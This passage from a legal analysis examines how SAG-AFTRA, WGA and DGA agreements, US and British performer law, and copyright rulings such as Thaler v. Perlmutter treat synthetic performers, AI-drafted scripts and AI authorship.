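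The new agreement drops the word "performer" and calls the character a "Synthetic". The union concedes nothing to the studios with this change, and the contract no longer describes software with a word that the union reserves for its members. The definition is almost the same in substance. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), circulated before the vote, still describes a digital asset that creates the clear impression of a natural performer, is not recognizable as an identifiable one, does not have a natural person's voice, and plays a role for which the producer has hired nobody. The detective with a human voice would therefore still fall outside the definition.

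Producers now accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and agree that human performers will continue to do the covered work. They also state that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise perform unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. Notice and bargaining now follow a fixed schedule, which Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects to take about a month.

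"Do not intend" is weaker than "will not", so a producer accused of breaking the commitment could reply that it had described its plans in good faith and then changed them. This reply is unconvincing because the next part of the deal lets the union seek damages if a producer violates "any of the foregoing", and that remedy would be unnecessary if the statement could not be violated.

Under the value test, a producer has to show that a Synthetic adds significant value over both an actor on set and a digital replica of a union member, because a replica can count as human performance. Suppose a studio wants Tilly Norwood to play a woman who falls from a burning tower, and argues that no actress could safely do the fall. The union can answer that an actress could consent to a replica that does the fall for her, and would earn money from it. Crabtree-Ireland said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New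 AI Protections* that replicas and synthetics differ very little in what they can do, so the comparison narrows the use of synthetics "in a very significant way".

Crabtree-Ireland's reasoning is sound for an anonymous face but weaker for a famous one. If Tilly Norwood acquired a following, a studio could argue that a replica of an unknown actress would not draw the same audience. The studio could also cast Tilly Norwood as an artificial character, which Crabtree-Ireland mentions among the justifications producers have used. The test may therefore do least to restrain Tilly Norwood, the AI character that prompted much of the worry.

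The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", and insiders told TheWrap that the two sides had not agreed on a definition. The largest open question is whether saving money counts as "value to the motion picture", for example if Tilly Norwood costs a tenth of what an actress would. The union could argue that the value must be visible in the film and that a saving benefits only the studio. A producer could argue that it spent the saving on better effects, which viewers can see.

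The union and the studios describe the vagueness differently. Crabtree-Ireland treats it as a deterrent, because a company that uses a Synthetic risks having an arbitrator disagree about the Synthetic's value. Two studio sources stressed that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them, and that studios are reluctant to commit to contract language for a technology without an established use. Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, expects the two sides to work out the rules on real projects and perhaps write something more concrete in the next contract. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, from a firm that represents employers, describes the result simply as a bargaining process.

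I expect uncertainty to deter cautious studios more than determined ones, and the first arbitration award could immediately change both sides' positions. If the arbitrator accepts cost as value, the test will restrain studios very little. The month of bargaining is a more reliable obstacle, but mainly for a producer who decides late to replace an actor. A studio that plans to use Tilly Norwood from the start can bargain while it is still writing the script.

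Under the new terms, damages "will not necessarily be limited" to what a natural performer would have earned in the role. If an actress would have earned $30,000 and an arbitrator could award no more than that, a studio would risk little by breaking the contract. At worst it would pay what it would have paid her anyway, and sometimes the union would not find out. An award above $30,000 would make breaking the contract more expensive than complying with it. The new wording permits a higher award but does not require one, and there is no formula for calculating it.

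### A fee in place of a test

Observers had expected the union to make a simpler request in 2026, for a payment into a fund equal to what a member would have earned in the role. People in the industry called this the "Tilly Tax". Studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter.

Under the 2025 SAG-AFTRA commercials contract, a producer who uses a Synthetic Performer alongside at least one human principal on camera must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of the first broadcast, according to DLA Piper (2025), the law firm that negotiated for the advertisers. A session fee is the basic payment for a day's shoot, so if it were $800, the producer would pay $1,200. The producer also owes pension and health contributions on that sum and, where they apply, on the fees a human would have earned each time the commercial ran. A commercial with only Synthetic Performers falls under a separate rule.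 Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues (2025), in *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, add that the money goes to the union's benefit funds, and that the contract accepts synthetic performers only if saving money is not the main motive.

The commercials contract therefore settles the question about cost that the film agreement leaves open. Its fee is predictable, and the union collects it without proving anything about value. However, an advertiser who can afford the fee may use as many synthetic performers as it likes, provided it can point to some motive besides cost. The actress who lost the job gets nothing directly, although she may benefit from the funds.

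### Repairs to the replica rules

The value test pushes studios from Synthetics toward replicas, so how much it helps actors depends on how well the replica rules protect them. The 2023 definition left a gap in those rules. It required a replica of a performer whom the studio employed to come from their "physical participation", which suggests a scan. Studios can now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage, and could then argue that this category did not apply because the performer never took part in making the replica. The category for independently created replicas did not apply either, because the performer had an employment arrangement for the role.

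The 2026 deal closes this gap by treating a replica made without a scan as an employment-based replica, with the same protections. It also sets the day performer rate as the minimum payment for using an independently created replica, which the 2023 terms left to bargaining, and adds residuals, the payments performers receive when a film is shown again. Producers may not use a replica during a strike if the performer's consent is required and the performer could refuse to work. From July 2027, they will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

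The animation agreements had taken a different approach. A voice actor's cartoon voice may sound nothing like the actor, so a recognizability test would protect few voice actors. The agreements instead define a replica made through employment by whether contracts or other business records link it to the actor. This definition applies even when no listener could tell whose voice it is.

### Video game characters that speak live

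Video game characters can now answer players aloud with words that no writer or actor prepared. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to the use, but SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with federal labor officials, arguing that the company had replaced union work without bargaining.

The video game agreement that members ratified that July covers this kind of speech as "Real-Time Generation" if the voice is a replica. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that the employer must disclose such use when asking for the performer's consent. The pay is also higher. Employers pay for an ordinary vocal replica by the line, with about ten words to a line. For a chatbot that speaks in a replica's voice, GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with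 game companies on AI and new contract* gives a minimum of 7.5 times scale, the union's basic rate. A flat multiple suits this work better because nobody knows in advance how much the character will say. Mondaq's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* adds that the minimums for live speech apply both to replicas from union work and to independently created ones.

A performer who has consented to a replica's live speech cannot withdraw that consent during a strike once the company has built the replica into the game, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*. The replica may therefore keep talking to players during the strike, in sentences the performer has never heard.

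A live character whose voice copies nobody seems to fall outside all of these rules. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, consent and pay are required mainly when output is "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer, and Frankfurt Kurnit's account of the full agreement lists no duty for a voice that isn't a replica. If a game company gave Tilly Norwood an invented voice and let it improvise with players for years, the agreement would apparently give no performer a claim. The omission is serious because a game character who improvises is closer to an autonomous AI agent than anything in the film agreements. It chooses its words during the performance, and only the people who built it could claim a part in them.

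| Agreement | When a character that copies nobody triggers a duty | What the producer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television, 2023 | It takes a human role from someone the producer would have hired | Notice and bargaining |
| Animation, 2023 | A synthetic voice replaces a voice actor, in any role | Notice and bargaining |
| Network Code, 2024 | As in film and television, 2023 | Notice and bargaining |
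| Commercials, 2025 | It appears with at least one human principal on camera | 1.5 session fees and contributions |
| Video games, 2025 | No rule in published summaries | Nothing specific |
| Film and television, 2026 | It takes a human role | Notice, bargaining on a schedule, and proof of "significant additional value" |

### Performers in treaties and British law

Union contracts protect performers against employers who have signed the contracts. Outside the United States, performers also have statutory rights, including rights against people who record or copy a performance without consent. The main international texts define "performer" by listing kinds of people. The Rome Convention of 1961 covers "actors, singers, musicians, dancers, and other persons" who perform literary or artistic works. The Beijing Treaty of 2012, on performances in film and other audiovisual works, repeats the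 list and adds people who perform expressions of folklore.

Neither treaty specifies natural persons, so in theory a program could qualify as a performer, but the rest of the Beijing Treaty rules this out. It protects performers who are nationals of a member country or who habitually live in one. It also gives them a moral right to be named and to object to distortions that harm their reputation, and this right continues after their death. A program has no nationality and can die only in a metaphorical sense. The occupations listed in the definition are also all human ones, so the usual rule of reading "other" after a list to cover only things of the same kind leads to the same result.

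British law is more explicit. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 defines a performance as, among other things, "a live performance given by one or more individuals". This definition combines the performer's status with a condition on how the performance takes place. Tilly Norwood meets neither condition, because software generates the images and no individual performs live. An actress in a motion-capture suit whose movements drive Tilly Norwood's body would probably qualify, because she performs live in front of the sensors, whatever face the viewer sees later. British law therefore handles this mixed case better than the SAG-AFTRA definition, because it attaches rights to the human contribution and does not have to classify the finished character.

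In Britain, when a broadcaster or nightclub plays a commercial recording, the performers are entitled to a fair share from whoever owns the copyright in the recording. Because only human performers have this right, the owner keeps everything if software sang the song, which makes a human singer the more expensive choice.

British performers' rights also give little protection against imitation. They cover a performance and the recordings of it. A new voice track that sounds exactly like an actor but copies no substantial part of any recording does not obviously infringe them, though the company may have copied recordings to train its model. Britain has no general right in a person's image or voice, so the actor has to rely on other claims, such as that the public was misled into thinking the actor had endorsed a product.

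### Disclosure and replica laws in the United States

The United States never joined the Rome Convention, and American performers rely mostly on contracts and state law. New York adopted the union's term "synthetic performer" in an advertising law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and that took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces an advertisement and knows it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose that fact. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

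New York's statute defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that its maker intends to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable one. This resembles the first condition in the 2023 film agreement, but New York left out the agreement's conditions on voice and employment. A cosmetics company that puts Tilly Norwood's face in a commercial must therefore disclose the synthetic performer even if it hires a human to read the script or an actress for a day. The union's definition handles both of these cases badly.

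The disclosure law's definition of a synthetic performer also requires only an intention to give the impression of a human performer, whether or not anyone is fooled. If a character stopped being a synthetic performer once viewers knew it was AI, labeling it would end the requirement to label it. The same reasoning supports judging the union's "clear impression" wording by what appears on screen.

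The law's reach is modest. It exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, television programs and video games if the character appears in the advertisement as it does in the work. The trailer for a Tilly Norwood film therefore needs no label. A $1,000 penalty is trivial for a national advertiser, though some will comply to avoid bad publicity. The law also requires only disclosure, so an advertiser can replace every actor in a commercial as long as it adds the label.

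Statutes on digital replicas protect performers whose voice or likeness is copied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice to the name and likeness that state law already protected. Since 2025, California has not enforced some contract terms that let a company use a replica for work the performer would have done in person. Such a term is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or union. These laws help actors outside the union, who have no collective agreement, but they do not protect an actor who loses a part to an AI-generated character that doesn't look like them.

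The NO FAKES Act would create a national right of this kind, letting individuals control highly realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It defines an individual as a human being, living or dead, so Tilly Norwood would have no such right. If a rival copied the character, Van der Velden's company would have to rely on copyright or trademark. The bill would apply to Tilly Norwood mainly if the character were a replica of someone else. A replica must be "readily identifiable" as an individual, but its maker need not have intended the likeness. This definition would cover the actress with the accidental double, whose case falls between two definitions in the film agreement, though a defendant would be liable only if they knew of the unauthorized use or avoided finding out.

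Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn and other sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it the next month. Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends.

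## Writers and directors in guild agreements

Justine Bateman complained that writers and directors had obtained a definition of a human in 2023 and actors had not. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) both got their employers to agree that AI is not a person. In the WGA agreement, this affects what a writer earns when a script begins with AI, while in the DGA agreement it determines who has to do the work. The difference matters most when a studio wants to do without a writer or director altogether.

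### From "person" to "literary material"

In Article 72 of the writers' basic agreement, the studios accept that AI is not a person, so AI is not a "writer" or "professional writer" and the text it produces is not "literary material". The WGA (2023) obtained this clause in the deal that ended that year's strike, and it remains in the 2026 agreement, which runs until May 1, 2030.

In the agreement, "literary material" means the written work for which writers receive pay, credit and rights, including stories, treatments (prose summaries of a planned film), screenplays and dialogue. Once AI text is excluded from this definition, a studio cannot use it to reduce what it owes a human writer, subject to some limits discussed below.

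The exclusion of AI text from literary material applies to both generative AI and the "traditional" AI used in visual effects, so a studio cannot avoid it by arguing about which kind of program wrote a script. It also covers "any prior" basic agreement, which prevents a studio from claiming that AI text counted as literary material under older terms.

All of this depends on the word "person", which in law often covers more than human beings. If a legislature made AI agents legal persons, a studio could argue that the reason for excluding them no longer applied. The argument would probably fail, because the parties agreed to the exclusion itself as well as the reason for it, and because the rest of the agreement assumes human writers. For example, it gives them health coverage and paid leave to bond with a newborn child. Still, the term "natural person" would have prevented the argument. According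 to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal, the parties replaced gendered pronouns throughout the agreement with nouns such as "writer", "employee" and "individual". This helps a little, because the Supreme Court held in *Mohamad* that "individual" ordinarily means a human being.

Article 72 bars a studio from requiring a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program such as ChatGPT to write the script. Because the agreement's definition of literary material excludes the program's output, the drafters described that output as text that would be literary material "if written by a writer". This description, unlike the definition of literary material, depends on the text's function. A studio may still require writers to use AI that generates no text of this kind, such as a plagiarism checker.

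### A screenplay that starts as an AI draft

Suppose a studio has an AI agent generate a complete screenplay, then hires a screenwriter to rewrite it. If a human had written the draft, she would be the second writer and the studio would owe her at least the minimum for a rewrite. Under Article 72, the AI draft is not "assigned material", the term for existing work that a studio gives a writer to build on. The studio must therefore pay her as if she had started from nothing.

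The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) sets the minimum fees for the year that began on May 2, 2026. The first writer of an original screenplay earns at least $126,899 on a film that costs $5 million or more. The AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) divide this into $103,822 for the screenplay and $23,077 for working without assigned material. The minimum for a rewrite is $46,152, so Article 72 is worth $80,747 to this writer.

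| Work | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay developed from an unpublished AI draft | $126,899 | $61,990 |
| Screenplay adapted from existing material, such as a novel | $103,822 | $50,448 |
| Page-one rewrite | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |

The WGA (2026) negotiated a new category, the page-one rewrite, for jobs in which the studio tells a writer to replace all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. The category applies to an "assigned screenplay", and an unpublished AI draft does not count as one. A studio that classified fixing an unpublished AI draft as a page-one rewrite would underpay the writer by $69,399.

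Employers also contribute 27.75 percent of a writer's pay to the pension plan, the health fund and parental leave. That comes to about $35,200 on a fee of $126,899, against about $12,800 for a rewrite. Including fees and contributions, hiring her as a first writer therefore costs the studio a little over $103,000 more than hiring her for a rewrite. As a first writer paid near the minimum, she also has a strong claim to a guaranteed rewrite at a further fee, which the agreement does not give to writers hired for a rewrite.

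If the studio later hires a second screenwriter to revise her version, the second writer earns the ordinary rewrite fee of $46,152, because the screenplay being rewritten is now a human writer's. The studio has then paid the same minimums it would have paid without the AI draft. Likewise, in television, if AI generates the story for an hour-long prime-time network drama and a writer turns it into a script, she earns at least $47,460 for story and script together, rather than $31,225 for the script alone.

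Article 72 also protects a writer's credit. An AI draft does not count as source material, the agreement's term for earlier work on which a script is based, so it cannot reduce her credit. Credit brings further payments, because a film's credited writers share 1.2 percent of the distributor's gross receipts from television and most online uses.

An AI draft cannot disqualify a writer from separated rights. The agreement reserves these rights in an original story for the writer who created it, even though the studio owns the script. They include rights to publish a book or stage a play based on the story, and payments if the studio makes a sequel. A writer who only revises someone else's original screenplay usually does not get them.

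A writer who changes a tenth of a good AI draft still receives the full fee, and she may be the only credited writer of a film whose dialogue she mostly did not write. The drafters accepted this to remove the studio's reason for starting with AI. Measuring her contribution would produce more accurate credits, but studios would again save money by starting with AI and would have a reason to understate her work.

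Article 72 is less helpful to writers who earn more than the minimum. If a studio already has a draft, it may offer $150,000 to a screenwriter who normally charges $400,000. The offer is above the minimum, and the article does not prevent it.

### Published material and edited drafts

The protections on pay, credit and separated rights apply only if the AI text "has not been previously published or exploited". The agreement already had a similar limit on its minimums for scripts that studios buy from professional writers, which apply only to unpublished and unexploited work. This limit made sense when publication usually meant that a publisher had invested in a book, but anyone can now publish an AI novel online in an afternoon.

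If the studio releases its AI thriller as an e-book and then hires the screenwriter to adapt it, she might be entitled to only $103,822, and the book could count as source material. The studios promised not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision", so the Guild could challenge the payment, but it would have to prove the studio's purpose. That would be easy if the studio published the e-book a week before hiring her and sold few copies, but much harder if it had a real publishing business. The promise also covers only the studio's own actions, so a studio could buy the film rights to an AI novel published by an unconnected company without breaking it.

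A published AI screenplay would put more money at stake. If a stranger posts one online and the studio buys it, the studio might offer the screenwriter only the $46,152 for a rewrite. The Guild could answer that AI text is never literary material, published or not, so there is no screenplay to rewrite. The studio could reply that the special protections for unpublished text would then be largely unnecessary. This argument has some merit, since arbitrators try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. Article 72 does not define "published" or "exploited", so the parties could also dispute whether posting a file on a website counts as either.

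An AI draft that a studio executive has edited is harder still to classify. The article covers material "produced by" generative AI but does not say how much a human must change before that description no longer applies. If an executive rewrote every fifth line, the studio might claim that the draft was now human work and pay the screenwriter only for a rewrite. The Guild would call this a pretext, and if an arbitrator accepted light editing as enough, writers would lose most of the protection. Disclosure is uncertain for the same reason. The WGA's guide for members, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that studios must disclose any material that AI generated or that incorporates AI text. The article itself only requires disclosure of material "produced by" AI, so a studio could argue that it need not mention AI's part in the edited draft.

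### A writer whose own agent drafts the script

The answer changes if the writer uses the AI. Suppose the studio hires the screenwriter to write the thriller from scratch and consents to her using AI. She has an AI agent plan, draft and revise the whole script overnight, then corrects a few scenes and delivers it. Under Article 72, when a writer "uses GAI [generative AI] in the course of preparing written material" with the studio's consent, the result is literary material, so she earns the full $126,899.

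In practice, whether text counts as literary material depends on who was using the AI agent that generated it. Text that qualifies when it comes from a writer's agent would not qualify if the studio's agent had generated it. The rule attributes the output of a writer's agent to the writer and treats the agent as her tool.

The phrase "in the course of preparing" suggests that the drafters imagined a writer who does much of the work and asks a chatbot for help with a scene. The article sets no minimum for the writer's own contribution. A studio could argue that someone who typed one instruction prepared nothing and only passed on text that AI produced. But the article covers a writer who "incorporates GAI-produced material", and the studio had agreed to the use of AI, so the writer has the stronger argument unless the consent was limited.

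A writer must get the studio's consent before using generative AI and must follow the studio's policies, which might allow research and outlines but no drafting. A studio may also reject a particular use, for example because it could weaken the film's copyright, since copyright protects only what a human created. A studio that consents to AI without specifying the tasks will have trouble objecting later if the writer used an agent for all of them.

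If the writer secretly uses an agent, she breaks the consent rule and can no longer rely on the sentence that makes her AI-assisted text literary material. The article does not specify what happens to her fee. The studio might demand it back, and the Guild might answer that she still delivered a script containing her own work.

Many screenwriters write an original screenplay before any studio is involved and then try to sell it. If such a writer used an AI agent for much of the drafting, no studio could have consented. A buyer could then argue that the script is AI text and not literary material, so the $126,899 minimum for buying an original screenplay from a professional writer does not apply. It would be odd for the agreement to protect a writer who delegates everything with a studio's permission but not one who delegated half the drafting before she had a buyer. The drafters could fix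 this by counting consent that the buyer gives at the time of purchase.

The ban on requiring writers to use AI would not stop a studio from setting a ten-day deadline for a screenplay and consenting to AI use by any writer who asks. A writer who refused to use an agent would find it hard to compete for that job.

### How the directors' agreement differs

The DGA represents directors and the people who work closely with them, including assistant directors, who run the set, and unit production managers, who oversee the budget and logistics. Under the 2023 agreement, generative AI is not a "person" and cannot take over the duties these members ordinarily perform, according to Variety's *DGA Delivers Details of Contract Terms on Artificial Intelligence*. Employers must also consult the director, or other employees the agreement covers, before using generative AI for the creative parts of a film.

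The directors' rule requires a person to do the work. An assistant director can use software to draft a shooting schedule, but the studio cannot give the task to an AI agent and leave the assistant director's job unfilled. The writers' agreement has no equivalent general rule that a writer must write the script.

A duty to consult does not give the director a veto, so a studio can overrule a director who objects to an AI-generated city skyline. In June 2026 the DGA (2026) announced a new agreement that gives the director control over AI-generated footage. It also renews the requirement that members' work "must continue to be performed by a person." Members ratified the agreement later that month, and its four-year term began on July 1.

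The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026), a handout for directors of television episodes, summarizes the new rule as "footage is footage". Many of a director's older rights concern the shoot. For example, a film may have only one director, who must direct all the principal photography, or main filming, in the original schedule. Without the new rule, a studio could have had a contractor generate a car chase on computers, claimed that nobody had filmed anything, and added the chase without the director. Under the 2026 agreement, the director directs the chase whether it comes from a camera or a computer.

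This is a good fix because it depends on what the material does in the film. The drafters did not have to define an artificial scene, the way SAG-AFTRA had to define a Synthetic, or decide how much of a shot may come from AI, since a shot that is half filmed and half generated is still footage.

"Control" here means the same limited rights a director has over ordinary footage. The DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) requires the director's contract to name the person with final authority over the cut, who may be a producer or an executive. That person can still shorten or remove the AI-generated chase. The director keeps a right to take part in creative decisions during editing and to see later cuts.

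The requirement that a person do the work also protects only work that still exists. If a studio generates a car chase instead of filming it over eight days on closed streets, the director supervises the result, but the assistant director loses those days of work because there is no set to run. No AI agent has taken over the assistant director's duties, because nobody needs to perform them. The agreement creates an employer-funded training program that may help some members move to other work, but the program does not replace the lost days.

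### What a studio can still do

The largest gap in the writers' agreement is that Article 72 does not require a studio to hire a writer, although it prevents the studio from using an AI draft to pay a writer less. If the studio films its AI thriller exactly as the agent wrote it, there is no literary material, no writing credit and nobody to receive the $126,899. In *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, the law firm Akin Gump reads the clause as a set of conditions on studios that give AI text to writers, and the clause's wording supports that reading.

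Other pressures make this plan unattractive for now. The studio would have a weaker copyright in the script, and the Guild could accuse it of replacing union work without bargaining, as SAG-AFTRA did over the Darth Vader character in *Fortnite*. But the agreement itself protects writers least when the AI is good enough to need no help. A studio that wants even one human revision owes a full first writer's fee. This rule is otherwise effective, but it gives a studio with an almost finished AI script a reason to avoid hiring any writer.

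The agreement protects jobs better on some television series, because it requires studios to employ writers. On many dramas for pay television and streaming services, a studio must keep the showrunner (the head writer) and at least two other writers from the writing staff during production. The 2026 agreement extends this requirement to more series from January 2027. An AI agent does not meet the definition of a writer, so it cannot fill one of those places.

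Under the directors' agreement, a studio cannot make a covered film without a director, even if AI generates every frame, but it can use far fewer people. One director could supervise in six weeks what used to take a large crew four months, and a person would still hold each remaining duty. The studio might also appoint a director who approves whatever the agent produces. The Guild's rules give that director the right to do more but cannot require the director to exercise it.

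The two agreements do not stop studios from licensing members' work to train AI. Since 2026, a studio must notify the WGA in writing when an unaffiliated company pays it for the use of scripts to train a commercial AI system available to the public, and must discuss the license if the Guild asks. The notice rule does not cover a studio that trains its own system on its own scripts. The directors' agreement also has new disclosure duties on training licenses, according to Jackson Lewis.

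A drafter who wanted to keep a human writer on every film could adapt the directors' rule to require a writer for any script under the agreement, while keeping Article 72 to protect that writer's fee. Studios would resist paying for a writer they might not want. The rule would also need some test of whether the writer did real work, to prevent studios from hiring one merely to sign off on an AI script.

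## Authors in copyright law

Copyright, the right to control copying of a work, belongs at first to the work's author. In the United States it arises as soon as the author writes the work down or records it. The Copyright Act of 1976 never defines "author", so judges have had to decide whether software can be one. They have decided that it cannot, so a studio that films an AI agent's script exactly as written may be unable to stop a rival from filming the same script. Judges have settled much less about whether a person who tells the software what to make is an author.

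### What the Copyright Act assumes about authors

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture produced by the Creativity Machine, a generative AI system he had built. He named the machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human being had created it. Thaler lost his court challenges to the refusal, first before a trial judge in 2023 and then in March 2025 before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. He has also tried to name an AI system as the inventor on patents.

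In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett held for the court that an author must be a human being. She looked at what the rest of the Act takes for granted about authors:

- **Ownership.** Copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
- **Term.** Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have lives.
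- **Inheritance.** Authors can cancel a transfer of their copyright after a number of years. If the author has died, that right passes to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- **Signature.** A transfer of copyright requires a document that the owner has signed. Millett wrote that a machine has no signature and no legal capacity to give one.
- **Nationality.** The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither.
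- **Intent.** People are joint authors only if they intend to merge their contributions into one work. "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything," Millett wrote.

Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as equipment that somebody owns, uses and repairs.

Some of these points are weaker than others. A rule that applies regardless of the author's nationality hardly implies that every author has one. The points about ownership and signature depend on legal incapacities that a legislature could remove, for example by letting AI agents hold property. The argument from the copyright term is also incomplete, because not every term depends on someone's death. When an employer counts as the author, copyright lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Millett replied that these periods approximate a human lifespan. A legislature would find it harder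 to give AI agents intent, but the Act mentions intent only in defining joint works.

Millett conceded that none of the provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. An author may be childless or have no fixed home. In the nineteenth century, copyright protected books by married women even though the law barred them from owning the copyrights. That example undercuts her earlier statement that an entity unable to own property cannot be an author. Her conclusion doesn't depend on that statement, because she argued from the Act as a whole. If "machine" replaced "author" throughout, the Act would refer to a machine's widow, children and death.

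The history supports Millett more firmly. The Copyright Office adopted an explicit rule in 1973 that a work must originate with a human being, and Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act three years later. A commission that Congress had set up to study new technology reported in 1978 that a computer was "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, that did only what a human directed. That description is good evidence of what Congress meant in 1976, which is what Millett was asking, even though it poorly describes an AI agent that plans and revises for hours.

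Thaler relied on a 2023 dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". The argument failed because a broad dictionary definition cannot override the meaning that the rest of a statute requires. The plaintiffs in *Mohamad* had made a similar argument about the word "individual", and it failed for much the same reason.

### Companies that count as authors

Thaler's best objection was that the Copyright Act already has non-human authors, so a machine could be one too. If an illustrator draws a poster as part of her job, the drawing is a "work made for hire", and her employer is legally the author from the start. This is how companies and governments become authors in law, even though their employees make the works.

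Millett answered that under the Act the employer "is considered the author", which is different from being the author. In her reading, a human being creates the work, and the law immediately passes the status of author to whoever hired that person. If Congress had wanted the word "author" alone to cover companies, it would not have needed the word "considered".

This argument relies heavily on the word "considered", but the structure of the rule supports it. A work made for hire must still be an "original work of authorship", and before generative AI, a human had some part in creating every such work. Congress could change the result by adding a similar sentence under which the user or owner of an AI system is "considered" the author of its output, without treating the software as a person.

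Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee and that its output was therefore a work made for hire. The Copyright Office's review board replied that he had no contract with the machine. The trial judge reasoned that the machine never had a copyright to transfer. Millett held that even a work made for hire must be created in the first instance by a human. A company therefore cannot gain copyright in an AI agent's output by calling the agent an employee.

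He also warned that the human authorship requirement would discourage people from making new work with AI. Millett thought this unlikely, because people can still claim copyright in what they make with AI's help, and the machine does not respond to economic incentives. She accepted that future machines might, giving Data from *Star Trek* as an example, and left that problem to Congress.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026, which the law firm Finnegan said left the human authorship requirement intact. The refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with Millett. Her ruling binds only courts in the D.C. Circuit, but in practice the question looks settled because other appeals courts had already taken the same position. They refused copyright in a wildflower garden and rejected a monkey's claim over photographs it had taken of itself.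 They protected a book attributed to celestial beings only as a compilation made by humans, and did not protect the supposed divine messages in it.

Millett did not decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not extend copyright to purely machine-made work even by amending the Act. She also refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had abandoned that argument in the Copyright Office proceedings. The next applicant can avoid Thaler's defeat by naming themselves as the author on the form, which is why a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect. The dispute is then over what that person contributed.

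### The Copyright Office on prompts

The Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025) that a human author has copyright in any expression they contributed to an AI output, but not in ideas. Copyright protects only the particular words, lines or sounds in which somebody expresses an idea, and anyone may use the idea itself.

Three kinds of human contribution to AI-generated work can qualify for copyright. Someone may feed their own work into the system, such as a drawing that remains visible in the result. They may change the output afterward. Or they may select and arrange pieces of it creatively, as the comic book artist Kristina Kashtanova did in *Zarya of the Dawn*. The U.S. Copyright Office registered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced.

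The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not make a user the author of an AI system's output, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. It relied on cases about people who commission work. The D.C. Circuit held that a charity was not an author of a sculpture merely because it had conceived the work and given the sculptor detailed suggestions. Similarly, a woman who told programmers what her employer's software should do was not an author of the code. But a man who gave a printer exact instructions for assembling a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only had to transcribe what he had already worked out. The legal question is therefore whether an AI system works out the expression itself, as the sculptor did, or only transcribes what the user has worked out, as the printer did.

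The Office tested this with a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture contained everything in the prompt. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, it also contained many details that the prompt had not specified and the system had chosen, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and a stray human hand. In a second test, the system turned a human's drawing into a photorealistic image. Foley & Lardner's *Clarifying the Copyrightability of AI-Assisted Works* explains that the Office regarded the elements of the drawing that survived in the output as protected.

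Copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag opposed a flat rule on prompts. They told the Copyright Office that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The Authors Guild replied, in effect, that the unpredictable path from prompt to output makes this hard to prove. The Kernochan Center, a research center at Columbia Law School, warned that one prompt can produce endless different pictures, so copyright in all of them would come close to owning a method of making pictures, which the Copyright Act forbids.

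The Office's evidence about unpredictability will become outdated as AI systems get better at following instructions each year, but its argument about commissions will last longer. A system that follows instructions better would leave out the stray hand, but it would still have to choose the cat's breed if the user had not. A human illustrator who follows a brief perfectly is still the author of everything the brief left open. Users of better systems should therefore be able to claim more only when they specify more.

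### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen's image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen made it with Midjourney, entering prompts at least 624 times. Each time, the system returned a grid of four images. He chose one, asked for variations on it, corrected flaws with Photoshop, and enlarged the image with other software. His copyright application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office knew he had used Midjourney only because the prize had made national news.

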